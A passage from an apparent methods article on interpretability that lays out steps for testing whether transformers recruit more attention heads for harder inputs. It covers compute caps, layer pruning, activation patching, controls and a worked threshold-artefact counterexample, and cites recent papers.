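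This test is cleanest in looped transformers, because researchers can impose a cap by stopping the loop early. *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (2026) describes models that run $L$ layers $R$ times, and researchers can change $R$ without retraining. Some of these models were trained with a random number of loops in each batch, so a low cap is less likely to put them in an unfamiliar state.

*Scaling to Tens of Thousands of Test-Time Iterations with Loop-Native Attention Residuals* (2026) caps computation at 1,872 layer evaluations (passes through one layer) per Sudoku puzzle and measures difficulty by the number of empty cells. Its looped model, InfiLoop, solved all the puzzles with 45 to 52 empty cells but only 84.1% of those with 58. A second looped model, FPRM, fell from 100% on puzzles with up to 51 empty cells to 77.9% at 58.

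InfiLoop fails on the harder puzzles first, but the cap explains only some of the failures. Its overall accuracy was 86.5% with half the budget, 90.9% with 1,872 evaluations and 92.74% with 24,960. The last increase used about thirteen times the computation but fixed only about a fifth of the remaining errors. If all these figures cover the same puzzles, that gain must have come from the harder ones, since the easier ones were already solved. Plotting accuracy against budget separately for each number of empty cells would show how much computation each level needs.

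Researchers can cap an ordinary transformer's depth by removing layers. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) finds that removing a single layer can sharply reduce maths and coding performance, while summarisation stays largely stable. According to *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains* (2025), models can lose 20–30% of their layers with little effect on perplexity or simple benchmarks, but removing more than a very few stops them from improving with longer reasoning as they normally do. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) also finds that middle and deep layers are essential for reasoning and generation, while shallow ones matter most for retrieval.

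These results fit the idea that demanding tasks need more layers, but the tasks are scored differently. One wrong digit can make a maths answer wrong, whereas a summary can lose a phrase and score almost as well. A fairer test would remove the same layers and compare versions of one problem that take different numbers of steps.

Removing a layer also changes what later layers receive. As *Rethinking Layer Redundancy* (2026) points out, the loss from removing two sets of layers together generally differs from the sum of their separate losses:

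$$\Delta(S_1 \cup S_2) \neq \Delta(S_1) + \Delta(S_2).$$

A pruned model may therefore fail because its remaining layers receive unfamiliar input, even if it still has enough layers for the problem.

### Step 7: patch the controlling signal

Steps 3 to 6 compare different prompts, which may differ in ways the researcher didn't think to match. Step 7 avoids this problem by keeping the prompt the same and changing one signal inside the model.

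Suppose that the residual stream at the end of the list has a direction $d$, of length 1, that reflects the number of objects. The researcher finds this direction on separate prompts, then replaces the target prompt's value along it with the value from a source prompt:

$$h' = h + \big(d^\top h_{\text{source}} - d^\top h\big)\,d.$$

Here $h$ is the target prompt's residual stream, and the rest of $h$ stays as it was. The researcher then repeats the measurement from step 3 on the patched model:

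| Objects in the prompt | Objects in the source of the signal | Heads needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 10 |
| 2 | 4 | 14 |
| 2 | 8 | 20 |
| 8 | 2 | 12 |

A change of the same size in a random direction leaves the two-object count at 10.

This is the strongest evidence that the input controls the number of heads. The prompt's words, its length and the position of the answer are identical before and after the patch, so they can't explain the change. The patch from another two-object prompt also shows that patching itself doesn't raise the count. The direction could still carry other information that changes with the number of objects, so the researcher should check what else it predicts.

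The closest published example controls the length of the output instead of the number of heads. Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026), in *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, gave Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct two random strings of equal length and the beginning of a third. The model normally predicts that the third string will end at about the same length. When they patched in activations from the ends of shorter strings in a source prompt, the predicted length matched the shorter length nearly as closely as it did when the unpatched model read the source prompt.

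The patches came from strings of 10–24 characters and went into prompts with strings of 30, 40 or 50 characters, so the experiment shows that the signal can end a string early, but not that it can make one longer. The patches replaced all the activations at the closing delimiters, and those activations may carry information other than length.

In a related task, the model had to write a sentence with a given number of words. Dunefsky and colleagues found three heads in layer 18 that read the target length. One had its largest output early in the sentence, one in the middle and one near the end. This suggests selection, although output sizes alone don't show that the model needs a different head at each stage.

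Sheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models*, changed how long models reason before they answer. They averaged the activations from just before the reasoning began for each difficulty level of maths problem, then subtracted the easiest level's average from each of the others. The four resulting vectors pointed in almost the same direction (cosine similarity of about 0.99) and were longer for harder problems. Subtracting a fraction of the vectors' average from a model's activations shortened its reasoning and generally lowered its accuracy, but didn't change the length of the final answer. This average vector works by changing the logit of the token that ends the reasoning.

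This method, called steering, provides weaker evidence than patching because it adds the same vector to every question. It shows that the vector can change the length of the reasoning, but not that the vector explains why the model reasons longer about some questions than others. Replacing a hard question's value along this direction with an easy question's value would test that.

Patching can also test selection if the researcher checks which heads the model uses, rather than how many. In a similar test, Kamath and colleagues swapped "yellow" and "red" features in the banana question, and different heads then attended to the fruit.

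If step 7 fails, the model may still use more heads for more objects. For example, each object could activate two heads of its own, without any signal for the total number of objects. The researcher could then patch the signal for one object at a time and check whether two heads become necessary or unnecessary.

### Step 8: run a positive and a negative control

A positive control shows that the procedure can detect a difference when there is one. Bayat Makou and colleagues used their small models with two rules as positive controls and set the criteria for success in advance. In the example, the control would be a model with a known number of heads per object. The researcher could train a small transformer with a mask that gives each object two heads of its own, so that 2, 4 and 8 objects need 4, 8 and 16 heads. If the procedure finds 5, 9 and 17, it is accurate enough to detect the claimed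 increase.

A negative control changes something that shouldn't matter. Bayat Makou and colleagues removed the ten distracting words from the copying prompts for Pythia-160M without changing the rule. The circuits for the short and long prompts had a Jaccard index of only 0.539, but 96.7% of the benefit transferred between them. In the example, the researcher replaces the objects with others of the same frequency and finds that four-object prompts still need about 14 heads. Rai and colleagues used random groups as the same kind of control for their clusters.

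### What rival explanations predict

This table compares the claim with five other explanations. It starts at step 3 because steps 1 and 2 only set up the comparison.

| Explanation | 3. Heads needed | 4. Difference compared with repeated runs | 5. Transfer | 6. Cap | 7. Patched signal | 8. Controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More objects recruit more heads | Rises with objects | Larger | Eight-object circuit works on two objects; the reverse fails, even with padding | Eight objects fail first, below 22 heads | Number of heads follows the signal | Difference in positive control only |
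| One fixed circuit | Same for all | No larger | Works both ways | All fail at the same cap | No change | Difference in positive control only |
| Several fixed circuits, chosen by prompt type | Different heads; number need not rise | Larger for which heads, not necessarily for how many | Fails both ways | Order depends on type, not number of objects | Heads may switch; number need not rise | Difference in positive control only |
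| Self-repair | Varies with how much backups compensate | Can be larger | Works both ways if all tests treat backups alike | Order changes when backups are removed first | No change after removing backups | Negative control may also show a difference |
| Heads chosen by their outcome | Rises only on prompts used in the search | No larger on new prompts | Works both ways on new prompts | No consistent order on new prompts | No change on new prompts | Negative control also shows a difference |
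| Threshold artefact | Rises unless confidence is matched | Larger | Works both ways after padding | Eight objects fail first unless confidence is matched | No change | Negative control shows a difference if confidence differs |

A mechanism that uses several fixed circuits, one for each prompt type, is also dynamic, because the input determines which circuit is used. It is an alternative explanation only to the claim that the model uses more heads.

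To support a claim about selection, it is enough to show that different inputs need different heads, that the difference exceeds the variation between repeated runs, and that the circuits fail to transfer. A claim about resource use requires the counts from step 3 and the cap from step 6. Both kinds of claim also require controls. Step 7 is optional, but a claim that one particular property of the input controls the mechanism should include it.

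### The same head counts without recruitment

The number of heads can rise from 10 to 22 even when the same heads do the same work on every prompt. Suppose that 24 heads each add 0.25 logits to the right object's lead, whatever the number of objects. The model answers every prompt correctly but is less confident when there are more objects. The researcher has matched the prompts for accuracy, but not for confidence, and uses the same tolerance of 0.05 as before:

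| Objects | Lead in logits | Probability of the right object | Lead needed to stay within 0.05 | Heads the model can lose | Heads needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.5 | 0.998 | 2.91 | 14 | 10 |
| 4 | 5.5 | 0.996 | 2.86 | 10 | 14 |
| 8 | 2.5 | 0.924 | 1.94 | 2 | 22 |

On two-object prompts, for example, losing 14 heads reduces the lead to $6.5 - 14 \times 0.25 = 3.0$, which is just enough.

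Several steps would wrongly support the claim. The increase appears in every repeated run, so it passes step 4. The 10-head circuit fails on eight-object prompts because losing 14 heads turns a lead of 2.5 into a deficit of 1. A cap also makes the eight-object prompts fail first.

The mistake becomes clear when the researcher compares only prompts with a lead of 4 logits. All three groups need 19 heads and fail at the same cap. Padding the two-object circuit to 22 heads also makes it work on eight-object prompts, since any 22 of the 24 heads are enough. Patching the supposed signal for the number of objects changes nothing.

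The rare-word circuits in the copying experiment may be a real case of this kind. They were larger than the common-word circuits, but Bayat Makou and colleagues found no reliable evidence of a different mechanism.

### Does the verdict depend on the level of detail?

One objection to the procedure is that almost any mechanism can look static or dynamic, depending on how finely the researcher divides the model. Circuits for the same task can share most of their heads and MLP blocks but hardly any neurons. In the invented example, the 10 heads and the 22 heads could all lie in the same nine layers, so the model would use more heads for more objects but not more layers.

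A claim that a mechanism is dynamic must state the level it applies to, such as heads or layers. "The model uses more heads" and "the model uses the same layers" can both be true, and researchers can test the predictions of each. Calling the model dynamic without saying which components change leaves it unclear what would count as evidence against the claim.

Researchers should also choose the level before they see the results, or report every level they tried. Otherwise, they can keep dividing the model until the circuits differ. A difference at a finer level needs its own repeated runs and transfer tests, because small components can have nearly equal scores and swap ranks by chance.

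Bayat Makou and colleagues, for example, limit their conclusion to connections between whole heads and MLPs. When they checked how the importance of shared edges was distributed across positions, the distributions differed slightly more between frequency bands than between repeated runs on the same band. The gaps in cosine similarity were small (0.002–0.006) but statistically significant. A small difference in these distributions is compatible with circuits that transfer well at the level of edges.
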